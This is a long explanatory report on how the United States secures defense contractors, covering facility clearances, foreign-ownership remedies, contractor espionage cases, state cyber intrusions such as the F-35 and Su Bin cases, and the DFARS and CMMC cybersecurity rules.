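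The proposal came 31 months after the contractor found the problem. The department already knew of the risk. Its *Final Notice of Violation* (2011) shows that it proposed a $425,000 fine that year for a similar incident at Idaho National Laboratory. Both proposed fines are small compared with the cost of the 2004 shutdown, and a contractor that operates a national laboratory has more to fear from losing its annual fee or its contract. But the department depends on contractors to report their own mistakes, and much heavier fines could discourage them from doing so. For that reason, it gives them credit for correcting problems when it sets a penalty.

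Enforcement also needs federal staff. Defense Daily, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported that NNSA's federal staff fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between late 2024 and early 2026, a drop of nearly 12 percent, while its workload reached its highest level since the Cold War. The current number is close to the "about 1,800" that GAO gave in 2024, when those employees oversaw more than 55,000 contractor staff, or roughly 30 each. The cut therefore mostly reversed a recent expansion. The published totals do not show how many of the 236 lost positions involved security.

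## Clearing companies: the National Industrial Security Program

The Energy Department protects nuclear weapons secrets mainly at a few large sites, but the Defense Department has to protect its secrets at more than 12,500 cleared facilities, which range from aircraft plants to offices with five employees. It does this through the National Industrial Security Program, which a 1993 executive order created to replace agencies' separate programs. DCSA administers the program for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies, and covers an estimated 90 to 95 percent of the government's classified contracts, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

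The program's rulebook is Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations (32 CFR Part 117). It requires a company to protect the secrets it receives and requires DCSA to check that the company does so.

### How a company gets a clearance

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, the government's finding that the company may have access to classified information. According to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a government contracting office or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and can do so only for work that requires such access. DCSA's *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025) explains that the sponsor files the request in DCSA's online system and the agency's Facility Clearance Branch reviews it.

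The company must be organized under American law, be located in the United States or its territories, and have a record of lawful business conduct. It must also fill three posts with people cleared to the same level as the facility. The senior management official is accountable for security and cannot delegate that accountability. The facility security officer runs the daily work, and a third official runs the insider threat program. In a small company, one person may hold more than one of these posts. Other people with power over the company, such as directors and majority shareholders, must either get clearances or accept a board resolution that bars them from classified information.

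A company with a facility clearance needs separate approval to store classified material on its premises. About 8,000 cleared facilities have no classified material or classified computers of their own. Their employees see classified material only at government sites or at another contractor's facility.

The insider threat program is supposed to combine warning signs that different offices might otherwise not share, such as personnel complaints and unusual computer use. Under the rule in the eCFR, a company must report possible espionage to the FBI in writing and send a copy to DCSA. It must report suspicious contacts and damaging information about cleared employees to DCSA. The rule says a company might not be liable for defamation over such reports, but it forbids reports based on "rumor or innuendo." A manager with only a vague suspicion about a colleague therefore has to judge whether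 it is solid enough to report.

DCSA does not publish a processing time for facility clearances. *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a post by Jones on a job board for cleared workers, says the agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returned 67 percent as incomplete as of December 2025. If the 67 percent figure is right, much of the delay starts with the applicants' paperwork.

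Employees then need their own clearances. Another post on the same site, *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, reports that in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 a Secret case took 109 days against a target of 40, and a Top Secret case 220 days against a target of 75. A company that wins its first classified contract may wait months before its engineers can start the classified work.

### Inspections and the loss of a clearance

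Department policy calls for a security review every 12 months at facilities that are allowed to store classified material or have an agreement to limit foreign ownership, and every 18 months at the rest. DCSA can change the schedule according to risk. One inspector can review a small office with no classified material in a day, while a large plant may need a team that includes computer specialists. Inspectors give each facility one of five ratings, from superior to unsatisfactory. The company must also inspect itself at least once a year, and its senior manager must certify to DCSA that it has fixed any problems.

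DCSA has two main sanctions. It can invalidate a company's clearance, which stops the company from bidding on or receiving new classified contracts while it corrects the problem. Existing work can continue if the government customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, DCSA can revoke the clearance, and the company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

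Revocation could ruin a small firm that depends on classified work. It is harder to use against the only maker of a weapon the military needs, because the government would lose its supplier. Invalidation gives officials a milder option, but it leaves a company with a known weakness holding secrets until the weakness is fixed.

### Foreign owners

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has ever used it, to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or disrupt classified work. Companies disclose their foreign ties on a standard form. The eCFR lists the factors officials must then weigh together, including the record of espionage against the United States, the sensitivity of the information, the size and source of the foreign stake, and any ownership by a foreign government.

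Loans and customers can matter as well as shares. DCSA may tell a company to change a loan agreement or earn less of its income abroad. For shareholdings, Corporate Compliance Insights reports that a remedy can become necessary once a foreign interest holds 5 percent. The main remedies, in rising order of severity, are:

| Remedy | When it may fit | What the foreign owner keeps | Limits on the company's access |
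|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot appoint a director | Its shares | None |
| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company | Its shares and board representation | None |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | A minority of board seats and a say in the business | The most sensitive categories may require a further government finding |
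| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company | The financial benefit and a veto over a few major decisions | None |

DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a Danish corporation that owns 25 percent of a cleared company's voting stock and can appoint someone to the cleared company's board. A security control agreement may be enough in that case, with at least one outside director who is a cleared American and has no ties to either company.

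Suppose the company makes sonar parts and the Danish owner wants to raise its stake to 60 percent. The company must notify DCSA when negotiations begin and submit a plan for limiting the owner's influence. Under a special security agreement, three cleared outside directors would sit on the board with one or two cleared American executives and one or two representatives of the owner. The owner's representatives could argue about prices and products, but they would be outnumbered and could not see classified information.

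The cleared directors would form a committee to oversee security. The company would also need a plan to separate its networks and email from its parent's, and it generally could not share a building with its parent.

If the Navy then wanted to give the company Top Secret sonar data, DCSA would first have to find that doing so was consistent with national security. Restricted Data would also require the Energy Department's agreement. A 2018 law removed the need for a national security finding for certain companies with British, Canadian or Australian parents. BAE Systems, Inc., the American subsidiary of a British arms maker, works under a special security agreement.

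The Danish owner could avoid the extra finding by accepting a proxy agreement. Three cleared Americans with no earlier ties to either company would then vote the owner's shares and run the company independently. A merger, a sale of most of the assets, or a bankruptcy filing would still need the owner's approval. A voting trust works nearly the same way, but the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. Either of these stricter remedies takes away most of the owner's control but gives the company freer access to secrets. If the two sides could not agree on a remedy that satisfied DCSA, the company would lose its clearance.

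These arrangements depend on the government knowing who owns each company. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA's system accepts only one change at a time and that getting a change approved, such as new ownership, can take a year.

### Five contractor spies

Rules on foreign ownership do little to stop a spy employed by an American company. Christopher Boyce, William Bell, James Harper, Chi Mak and Dongfan Chung all took information from American defense contractors. Their cases span about thirty years. The first three predate the 1993 program, but an earlier Defense Department program with similar clearances and inspections covered the companies involved.

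TRW, a company that worked on spy satellites for the CIA, hired 21-year-old Christopher Boyce in 1974 as a clerk at its plant in Redondo Beach, California. He was soon working in a vault that handled coded messages about the satellites. From 1975 until late 1976, he gave secrets to a childhood friend, Andrew Daulton Lee, who sold them at the Soviet embassy in Mexico City. Mexican police arrested Lee outside the embassy in January 1977 and found film of Top Secret documents on him. That led the FBI to Boyce, who had already left TRW. Boyce later told a Senate subcommittee that the vault's staff drank on the job. Inspectors or a supervisor might have noticed the drinking.

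William Bell was a radar engineer at Hughes Aircraft with a Secret clearance and money troubles. Marian Zacharski, a Polish intelligence officer who worked as a machinery salesman, lived in the same apartment complex and befriended him. From the late 1970s until 1981, Bell photographed documents on radars and missiles in exchange for about $110,000. The FBI learned of the operation from a Polish source, usually described as a defector. Bell confessed when agents confronted him and later wore a recorder to a meeting with Zacharski.

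James Harper, a freelance engineer in California, had no clearance. His girlfriend, Ruby Schuler, was a secretary at Systems Control, a contractor that studied how to defend American missiles against attack. Between 1979 and 1981, Harper used her access to copy documents and sold them to Polish intelligence for about $250,000. In 1981, he approached the CIA anonymously through a lawyer, hoping to trade information for immunity. An American source inside Polish intelligence also gave the FBI information that pointed to him, and agents arrested him in 1983.

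**Chi Mak**, an engineer at Power Paragon, held a Secret clearance and worked on quiet electric propulsion for Navy ships. The FBI began investigating him in 2004 after a tip whose origin is unclear from public accounts. Agents searched his trash and hid cameras in his home. They arrested him in October 2005, as his brother prepared to carry an encrypted disk to China. Prosecutors said he had been passing information since 1983. A jury convicted him in 2007 of offenses including conspiring to export military technology without a license.

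Dongfan Chung worked on the space shuttle at Rockwell and then at Boeing, which bought Rockwell's space business in 1996. He had held a Secret clearance. He was in contact with Chinese officials for more than two decades, beginning around 1979. The FBI found his name in papers at Mak's home, and in 2006 agents found more than 250,000 pages of company documents in Chung's house. A judge convicted him of economic espionage in 2009.

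No known first lead in these cases came from a company's security staff or a government inspection. An arrest abroad exposed Boyce, Polish sources exposed Bell and Harper, and the Mak investigation led to Chung. Mak's case is the least certain because of the unexplained tip. The program therefore failed to detect the spying in at least four of the five cases, and Chung's spying lasted the longest.

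These cases probably make the program look worse than it is, since an employee who reports a foreign approach rarely makes the news. GAO reports that DCSA reviewed thousands of likely foreign attempts to obtain classified information and technology from industry in 2023. Nobody outside the government can tell how many would have succeeded. Contractors also didn't have to run insider threat programs until 2016, ten years after Chung stopped working at Boeing.

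Better enforcement of the rules for classified information might not have stopped Mak or Chung. The technical data at the center of their trials was export-controlled or proprietary, and much of it was unclassified. The program covers classified information. Compliance with the CUI rules falls outside it, according to the eCFR, although in some cases DCSA may check both during the same visit.

### What recent reviews found

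In fiscal 2023, department policy required reviews at 9,611 facilities, and DCSA completed 3,618. At that rate, the average facility would get a review about once every two years and eight months. DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. Its staff told GAO that each year of delay leaves 1.5 to 2.5 times as many weaknesses for inspectors to find. DCSA wants more inspectors, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but longer gaps do give mistakes more time to accumulate.

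DCSA's industrial security staff grew from 403 to 479 in fiscal 2025. More than half of the new positions went to headquarters, and the field staff of 329 was only 10 larger than in 2021. There are about 38 facilities for each field employee. In 2023, DCSA said it could oversee only 25 to 30 percent of cleared industry as required. It offered the Pentagon three plans for reducing the shortfall, and its preferred plan would have added 436 people. By September 2025, the Pentagon had adopted none of them. Pentagon officials said the request lacked supporting data and a clear link to policy requirements.

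DCSA has tried to make better use of its staff by assigning about 5,000 lower-risk facilities, which hold no classified material, to a center that works remotely. In June 2025, the center had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups with regional staff criticized it. One said that every facility they had visited from the center's list was "a mess." The regional offices compete with the center for staff, which may have influenced these opinions, but the center's leaders agreed that it was understaffed. The center must conduct 800 to 1,200 remote reviews in fiscal 2026, up from 100 the year before.

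DCSA recorded 815 security violations that were open at some point in fiscal 2025. Contractors reported most of them, and most involved classified information that had ended up on an unclassified computer system. At the end of the year, companies had still not fixed 1,032 weaknesses that inspectors had on file. The largest groups concerned procedures and training. Fixing these weaknesses is useful, but perfect training records would not necessarily stop an engineer from copying documents he is allowed to read.

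Insider threat programs are meant to catch that engineer, but DCSA staff in half of the focus groups said many companies did not run them effectively. One inspector asked a five-person company about its program and was told, "we look at each other and that's it." Staff also complained that some companies filled in their annual self-inspections without inspecting anything, which makes self-inspection a poor substitute for the visits DCSA cannot make.

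*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organization RAND, compared security rules in seven American settings. It found that such systems work less well if any of four things is weak: institutional capacity, security requirements, verification or enforcement. The National Industrial Security Program has detailed requirements and can impose a severe penalty, revoking a company's clearance. But it lacks the capacity to do all the verification it promises, so many companies can go years without a visit that might lead to revocation.

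The Department of Defense accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for the staff shortage. Pentagon officials have considered giving more inspection work to the armed services and allowing longer gaps between reviews. Longer gaps would help DCSA meet its schedule without inspecting any more facilities.

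## Detecting network theft: state intrusions into defense contractors

DCSA's inspectors mainly check how companies guard classified information, but hackers working for foreign states have taken much of what they wanted from unclassified company networks. Nothing appears to be missing afterward, because the hackers copy files and the owner keeps the originals. But a company has several chances to notice the theft, since an intruder has to enter the network, find the right files, copy them and send them out.

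### The F-35 program

In April 2009, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* that spies had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35 stealth fighter. Current and former officials said the intruders had come in through the networks of two or three contractors. They had been inside since at least 2007, and investigators were still finding signs of them in 2008. At least one breach seems to have occurred in Turkey, an ally helping to develop the plane. The spies encrypted the data as they took it, so investigators could not tell exactly what was stolen. The officials did not say who first noticed the intrusions.

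Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, said it believed the Journal was wrong about successful attacks on the program. Its chief financial officer added that the company knew of no breach of classified information. Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program* pointed out that he and the Journal could both be right if the thieves took only unclassified files. According to the Journal's sources, the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection.

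Later testimony supports that reading. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told senators in June 2013 that he was reasonably confident that classified F-35 information was safe but "not at all confident" about the unclassified information (Alexander, *Theft of F-35 data let rivals catch up*). Breaking Defense (2013) reported that thieves were taking the unclassified data from contractors' computers.

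More evidence came in January 2015, when the German magazine Der Spiegel published National Security Agency (NSA) documents leaked by Edward Snowden. According to The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015), one document described Chinese hackers taking "many terabytes" of F-35 data, including the number and types of radar modules and detailed engine schematics. Nextgov's *Chinese Cyber Spies Stole Australian and U.S. Fighter Jet Secrets* (2015) reported that the theft occurred at Lockheed in 2007.

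The NSA wrote these documents for internal use, so it had less reason to exaggerate than an agency making a public case. The Washington Free Beacon reported that the NSA could also break into foreign intelligence services and copy what they had collected from others. The agency may therefore have seen F-35 files in Chinese hands. A larger figure of 50 terabytes covers thefts from American defense and government networks as a whole, though some accounts apply it to the F-35.

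### QinetiQ North America

The American arm of QinetiQ, a British defense company, failed to remove intruders from its networks for about three years despite warnings. Bloomberg News reported in May 2013 that Chinese military hackers had taken information on the company's drones, satellites and military robots, and on the Army's combat helicopters. The hackers had reached "almost every corner" of its US operations, according to a summary in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Cyber Intrusions Affecting U.S. Transportation Command Contractors*.

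QinetiQ's first known warning came from the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which told the company in December 2007 that data was leaving two employees' computers. A month later, NASA complained that someone was attacking its network from a QinetiQ machine. The company treated these as isolated incidents, according to Bloomberg. Attackers later took about 20 gigabytes of data from one division over 251 days.

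Much of the evidence consists of emails and reports from HBGary, a security firm that QinetiQ had hired. The public might never have learned of the theft from QinetiQ if the hacking group Anonymous had not broken into HBGary in 2011 and published its files.

### Su Bin and the C-17

The case of Su Bin rests on firmer evidence, because he admitted his part in court. Su, a Chinese citizen living in Canada, ran an aviation technology business there. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement for Defendant Su Bin*, he admitted conspiring with two people in China, beginning in October 2008, to break into the computers of Boeing and other companies. Chinese military officers did the hacking, according to the department's *Chinese National Who Conspired to Hack into U.S. Defense Contractors’ Systems Sentenced*.

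Su's job was to choose what to steal. After a hacker got into a company's network, he emailed Su lists of the files he could reach. On January 21, 2010, the hacker asked which files on Boeing's C-17 military transport were important. Four days later, Su sent back a list with the useful ones marked in yellow. Su also translated stolen documents and helped write reports on their value, because he hoped to sell the data.

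This division of labor took time, which could have given Boeing's security staff extra days to notice an intruder. The plea agreement does not indicate whether they did. The conspiracy lasted more than five years, but the hackers were not necessarily inside Boeing's network for all of it.

A 2014 FBI complaint cited a report in which the conspirators claimed to have taken 630,000 C-17 files totaling 65 gigabytes. They wanted to be paid for the data, so they had reason to inflate these numbers. Su was arrested in Canada in July 2014, and a judge later sentenced him to 46 months in prison. Most of the evidence in the plea agreement comes from emails between the conspirators, so investigators eventually learned a lot about the operation, but the public still doesn't know what first led them to it.

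### How Lockheed caught an intruder

In March 2011, the security company RSA announced that hackers had stolen information about its SecurID tokens. These small devices show a constantly changing number that an employee types as a second password. According to MPR News' *Lockheed attack highlights rise in cyber espionage* (2011), RSA's technology protected some of the world's most closely guarded data. RSA noticed the intrusion while it was under way, but too late to prevent the theft. The next year, the director of the NSA told senators that China was responsible.

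Two months after RSA's announcement, someone used the stolen information to get into Lockheed's network. The intruder had working credentials belonging to one of Lockheed's business partners. Steve Adegbite, a Lockheed security director, said in 2013 that his team almost missed the intruder, who at first looked like a new person in the department. Then the intruder set off alarms by trying to collect data unrelated to the partner's work. Lockheed said it lost no customer, program or employee data.

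The controls on entry therefore failed, but Lockheed limited the loss by detecting the intruder while the intruder was searching for files. Most of the evidence comes from Lockheed, which had a reputation to protect and had already disputed the F-35 reports. But RSA confirmed that the attacker had used information stolen from RSA, and nobody has since produced files taken in the attack.

Lockheed had several advantages. Its analysts studied earlier attacks on the company and watched for the same groups to return. They also knew how partners normally used the network well enough to notice unusual activity. This kind of monitoring was fairly new. Five years earlier, companies had found it hard even to tell whether anyone was hacking them, according to a security executive quoted by MPR News. Lockheed could spread the cost of a full-time team over tens of billions of dollars in annual sales.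 RSA had also warned it, through an announcement, that the tokens might no longer be safe.

Size helped but was not enough. Boeing was as large as Lockheed, and QinetiQ North America could afford outside specialists. If Bloomberg's account is right, QinetiQ's early mistake was to treat connected intrusions as unrelated.

### An Australian supplier and a Navy contractor

A company with one IT employee can hardly maintain a team of analysts. An Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees had only one IT employee in July 2016, when an intruder got in through poorly maintained software. The firm was four levels down the supply chain from the main contractors. Over the next few months, the intruder took about 30 gigabytes of data on the F-35, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a guided bomb kit and several Australian warships.

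The firm did not detect the intruder on its own. A partner organization told Australia's signals intelligence agency about the breach in November 2016, and the agency sent people to help. An agency official described the case at a conference in October 2017. Australian officials said the data was commercially sensitive but unclassified, and they did not know who had taken it. A minister said it could have been a state or someone else, so the case is better evidence of a supplier's weak security than of state espionage.

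In June 2018, the Washington Post reported a more serious loss. Citing unnamed US officials, it said that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data that January and February from a contractor for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Rhode Island. The files covered Sea Dragon, a secret project that included plans for a submarine-launched supersonic anti-ship missile. They also contained sensor data and an electronic warfare library.

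All of this material was on the contractor's unclassified network. Officials told the Post that, taken together, it could be considered classified, which is the risk of aggregate loss described in DCSA's guide to CUI. The officials did not name the contractor or say who discovered the theft, so it is unclear whether this was another small firm. The Post left out some details about the missile at the Navy's request.

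The size of a theft in gigabytes is a poor measure of its importance. The Australian firm lost about a twentieth as much data as the Navy contractor, but a few pages of specifications can matter more to an adversary than thousands of routine files.

### The Transportation Command inquiry

Famous cases cannot show how often intrusions occur or how many the government hears about. A Senate inquiry tried to find out for contractors working for US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and equipment around the world. The command depends heavily on private companies. Airlines, for example, provide more than 90 percent of its passenger capacity.

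The Senate Armed Services Committee began the inquiry in April 2013 and published an unclassified version of its report in September 2014. It counted about 50 successful intrusions or other cyber events at the command's contractors in the year beginning June 2012. At least 20 of these were successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats, skilled and patient attackers who often work for governments. The committee attributed all 20 to China, and the command knew of only two of them.

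The figure of 20 combines 11 intrusions that contractors reported with nine that government agencies reported. The committee asked 11 contractors what they had found on their own networks in the first half of 2013. Eight knew of no intrusions. The other three listed 32, and the Defense Department or the FBI linked 11 of those to advanced persistent threats. The committee also asked government agencies about 79 contractors. The FBI had notified 16 of them about 20 events, including at least nine successful intrusions by advanced persistent threats. The command had heard about one intrusion from each count.

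The total is approximate because agencies often could not tell whether their records described the same intrusion, and because one of the 32 intrusions that contractors reported took place in August 2013, after the period ended. The true number may well be higher, since the eight companies that reported none may have failed to detect intrusions.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors* reports that the Chinese military took emails, passwords and computer code from one contractor between 2008 and 2010. In 2012, it got into several systems aboard a commercial ship working for U.S. Transportation Command. The concern went beyond theft, because a spy with enough access to copy a shipping schedule in peacetime might also be able to alter or delete it in a war.

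### Why the reports did not arrive

In 2010, the command began adding a clause to its contracts requiring companies to report certain intrusions. More than 80 companies were subject to the clause, but by August 2013 the command had received only two reports. Both came from companies that did not think they had to report.

The clause covered intrusions that "affect" Defense Department information. The command meant any break-in to a system that held or carried such information, but none of the contractors that discussed the clause with the committee read it that way. One airline thought it had to report only if an intruder had stolen or damaged the information. Another company believed the clause applied only to one subcontractor's network, then found contract documents on its own systems and other subcontractors' systems. A third company found 24 intrusions, but its contract included the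 clause only as an option that the command had never exercised.

Even a contractor that understood the clause could have left a serious intrusion unreported without violating it. Some airlines that had promised the military many aircraft for a crisis flew almost no military missions in peacetime, so their networks held little Defense Department information. A foreign military could have gained lasting access to such a network without the airline having to report it. The clause also called for contractors to distinguish a state's hackers from ordinary criminals, which they had trouble doing.

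Reporting was also slow. One company had agreed to report intrusions to the Defense Cyber Crime Center within 72 hours if possible, but it took between four and nearly seven months.

Government agencies did not tell the Transportation Command about many of the intrusions they knew of. Under a 2011 agreement, the FBI had to tell the Defense Department when a foreign power hacked one of its contractors. But the FBI often did not know which part of the department used a company, and the command had not given the FBI a list of its contractors. Air Force investigators knew about 11 of the 15 events that the FBI had linked to advanced persistent threats. They needed the FBI's permission to tell the command, but the FBI received no request from them or from the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor.

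The Defense Cyber Crime Center normally removed victims' names from the reports it circulated, so the command could not tell whether an intrusion affected one of its contractors. It therefore had no basis for asking who the victim was, and it never did. The committee found no rule that should have stopped any of these agencies from informing the command once they had the necessary approval.

On January 30, 2014, as the inquiry was ending, the command gave the FBI and the Air Force investigators a list of 80 companies that did not show which were essential in a crisis. Congress then worked on tighter reporting requirements. FCW's *Transportation Command upbeat in cyber progress report* (2015) describes July 2015 testimony in which the command's leader and his likely successor told senators that its security had improved. Their testimony is weak evidence of better reporting, because both men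 had an interest in showing progress and nobody had repeated the committee's count.

In most of the 20 intrusions, a contractor or an agency had detected the intruder, but the organization that relied on the contractor did not know about the intrusion and so could not plan around the loss.

### Russian and Chinese activity since 2020

In February 2022, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported similar intrusions by Russian state hackers, who had regularly targeted cleared contractors, large and small, since at least January 2020. The hackers had kept access to some networks for at least six months and had taken unclassified and export-controlled information.

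That October, the same agencies reported that several groups of skilled hackers had probably broken into a single defense organization. Some had access as early as January 2021, about ten months before CISA began its response. The agencies did not name the organization or a responsible country.

Other warnings concern the kind of access that worried the Senate committee. In February 2024, US agencies said that Chinese hackers had been inside some American infrastructure networks, including transportation networks, for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. In May 2025, the United States and its allies accused Russian military intelligence of hacking companies that delivered aid to Ukraine. These advisories seldom name a victim, and they rest partly on secret intelligence, so outsiders cannot check the attributions.

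Google's threat analysts published a survey of the field in February 2026. It had four main themes, The Hacker News (2026) reported:

- attacks on companies whose technology is in use in the war in Ukraine
- direct approaches to employees, and abuse of hiring, by North Korean and Iranian groups
- Chinese groups' use of devices at the edge of a company's network as a way in
- the risk that breaches of manufacturers pose to the defense supply chain

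Two of these themes make detection harder. Iranian spies have set up imitation recruitment sites, and other hackers write to defense workers at their personal email addresses. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Threats to the defense industrial base* reports that employers' security staff often cannot see these approaches. Edge devices cause a similar problem because companies often leave them unmanaged. Kovacs, a SecurityWeek reporter, noted that Google had found more spying on the sector by China-linked groups than by any others, and that some of their intrusions lasted a long time.

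Hackers also target small firms, including startups that make specialized parts such as drone components. In Help Net Security's *The defense industrial base is a prime target for cyber disruption*, Google analyst Luke McNamara says the biggest mistake he still sees is the belief that hackers care only about the largest contractors. He thinks some states now want to reduce a country's ability to produce weapons in wartime as well as steal its designs.

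Google sees many intrusions that governments never disclose. Its subsidiary Mandiant spent more than 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). But Google also sells protection against these threats, and its clients are not a random sample of defense companies, since a small supplier that has never hired an investigator won't appear in its data.

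### What the intrusions have in common

| Intrusion | Known period | First known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 contractors | At least 2007 to 2008 | Not public |
| QinetiQ North America | 2007 to 2010 | Naval investigators |
| Boeing and others (Su Bin) | Conspiracy from 2008 to 2014 | Not public |
| Lockheed Martin | May 2011 | Lockheed |
| Australian supplier | July to November 2016 | A partner of the signals agency |
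| Navy contractor | January to February 2018 | Not public |

Where public evidence identifies the stolen data, it was mostly unclassified and stored on company computers connected to the internet. Keeping classified files on isolated networks seems to have protected them reasonably well, although a government that discovered a theft from such a network would have strong reasons not to announce it.

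Intruders also stayed for months or years in several cases, and Lockheed is the only company in the table known to have caught one quickly. Short intrusions that fail are less likely to become public, so the typical attempt may be briefer than the table suggests. Still, intruders in one case needed only two months to take 614 gigabytes.

Small suppliers are vulnerable, but some of the largest known losses came from substantial companies, including Lockheed, Boeing and QinetiQ North America. Size probably matters more to what happens after a break-in than to whether one occurs. A large company can at least look for an intruder, while a firm like the Australian supplier may depend entirely on someone else to report one.

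Outsiders discovered the intrusion in two of the three cases where the discoverer is publicly known. But in the Senate inquiry, three contractors found 11 of the 20 state-linked intrusions themselves. All three had staff who looked for intrusions, and two were information technology companies. In the FBI's cases, however, the bureau usually contacted the victim first. An outside warning may come only after the files have been stolen, and it helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it.

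## Setting security rules for contractors and checking compliance

In the known cases, hackers who broke into defense contractors took mostly unclassified files, which the facility clearance rules do not cover. The Department of Defense protects these files through its contracts, which since 2016 have required contractors that handle them to follow a long list of security practices. For most of that time, the department has looked for an affordable way to check that contractors comply, and in July 2026 it suspended its most ambitious attempt.

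### What the contract requires

The main rule is a contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, from the Defense Department's supplement to the federal purchasing regulations. It applies to "covered defense information," which is roughly the CUI that a company receives or produces under a defense contract. A company that accepts the clause must protect this information on its own computers, report hacking, and pass the same duties to subcontractors that handle it. Any outside cloud service the company uses must also meet a federal security standard.

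The company must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it. This includes any hacking with a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its information, so the company can't wait for proof that files were stolen. Contractors had read the Transportation Command's older clause much more narrowly. The company must also keep copies of the affected computers' contents for 90 days in case the department wants to examine them. But the 72 hours start only when someone notices the intruder, so the deadline doesn't help when a company never notices, as happened with the Australian supplier.

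To protect the information, a company must meet 110 requirements in NIST SP 800-171, a publication of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology. Some are technical, such as logging computer activity, and others are as simple as escorting visitors. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to comply. Companies that handle only federal contract information, which is nonpublic but less sensitive than CUI, must meet 15 basic requirements, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

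### How a company scores itself

At first, the department mostly accepted contractors' own claims that they complied. Its inspector general reported in 2019 that companies were not consistently meeting the requirements for protecting CUI. Since November 2020, contractors have had to score their own compliance and post the result in a government database.

A company's score starts at 110 and falls by five, three or one points for each requirement it does not meet. A company can lose five points for failing any of 44 requirements, a deduction the Defense Department reserves for gaps that could let an intruder exploit the network or take controlled unclassified information (CUI). Another 14 requirements carry a three-point deduction and 51 carry a one-point deduction. The remaining requirement, a written security plan for the company's systems, has no point value because a company without a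 plan cannot calculate a score. A company that had a plan but met no other requirement would score −203.

Suppose a machine shop with 40 employees makes brackets for a fighter jet and has seven gaps:

| Gap | Points lost | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 110 |
| Keeps no logs of computer activity | 5 | 105 |
| Never scans its computers for known flaws | 5 | 100 |
| Asks only administrators and remote users for a second proof of identity | 3 | 97 |
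| Encrypts CUI with software the government has not validated | 3 | 94 |
| Keeps unencrypted drawings on tablets | 3 | 91 |
| Has never tested its plan for responding to an incident | 1 | 90 |
| Lets visitors walk around unescorted | 1 | 89 |

Even with a score of 89, the shop might never learn that an intruder had copied its drawings, because it keeps no logs. It also would not pass the certification program described below. That program can give a company with at least 88 points a conditional certificate and 180 days to fix its remaining gaps, but only certain minor gaps can wait. The shop could postpone the incident test and the encryption software, but it would have to fix the other five gaps before getting the conditional certificate.

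Self-reported scores can be badly wrong. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, posted a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, its consultant calculated a score of −142. The company did not correct the posted score until June 2023, after receiving a government subpoena, and it later paid $4.6 million to settle a fraud case. A settlement like this does not show how common such errors are, because prosecutors pursue the worst cases. The inspector general's 2019 report cannot show this either, because companies had not yet begun posting scores, and GAO's 2026 review does not compare posted scores with the results of government checks.

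### The certification program

In late 2019, Congress ordered the Department of Defense to develop a consistent cybersecurity framework for contractors, and the department established the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The program mostly checks whether companies meet existing requirements, and only its top level adds new ones.

The first version had five levels. Companies complained about its complexity and cost, and small businesses were especially worried about paying for outside assessments. In November 2021, the department cut the levels to three and allowed more companies to assess themselves.

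| Level | Information | Requirements | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defense-related CUI, an outside assessor, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | The same 110 plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, the company must also affirm each year that it still meets the requirements.

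The outside assessors are private firms that the contractor hires and pays. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB authorizes these firms under a contract for which the government pays nothing. Before authorization, each firm must pass a Level 2 assessment by the department's assessors.

In October 2024, the department finished the rule establishing the revised program. A second rule, which put CMMC into contracts, took effect on November 10, 2025, nearly six years after Congress gave its order. MeriTalk (2026) reported that the department planned four phases. The first phase required self-assessments. Outside assessments for Level 2 would begin on November 10, 2026, and government assessments for Level 3 a year later. By November 2028, the program would apply to all covered contracts.

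It was doubtful whether there would be enough assessors. By December 2025, the Cyber AB had authorized 92 firms, and 633 people held an assessor's certificate. The department's 2024 rule estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. With only 92 firms, each would have to assess about 275 companies a year. More firms were seeking authorization, including 14 that had already passed their government assessment, but the total would have to grow several times over.

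GAO found that the department had not worked out what to do if the private sector could not supply enough assessors. Officials said they could waive the assessment requirement where necessary. GAO replied that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using them often could undermine the program's purpose. Its report gives the number of assessors but not the number of contractors that had earned a certificate.

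### What certification costs

In 2021, the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* puts an outside Level 2 assessment at the top of this range, at $104,670 or more. The Small Business Administration's estimate was much higher, at about $593,800 per small firm, according to Regulatory Oversight (2026).

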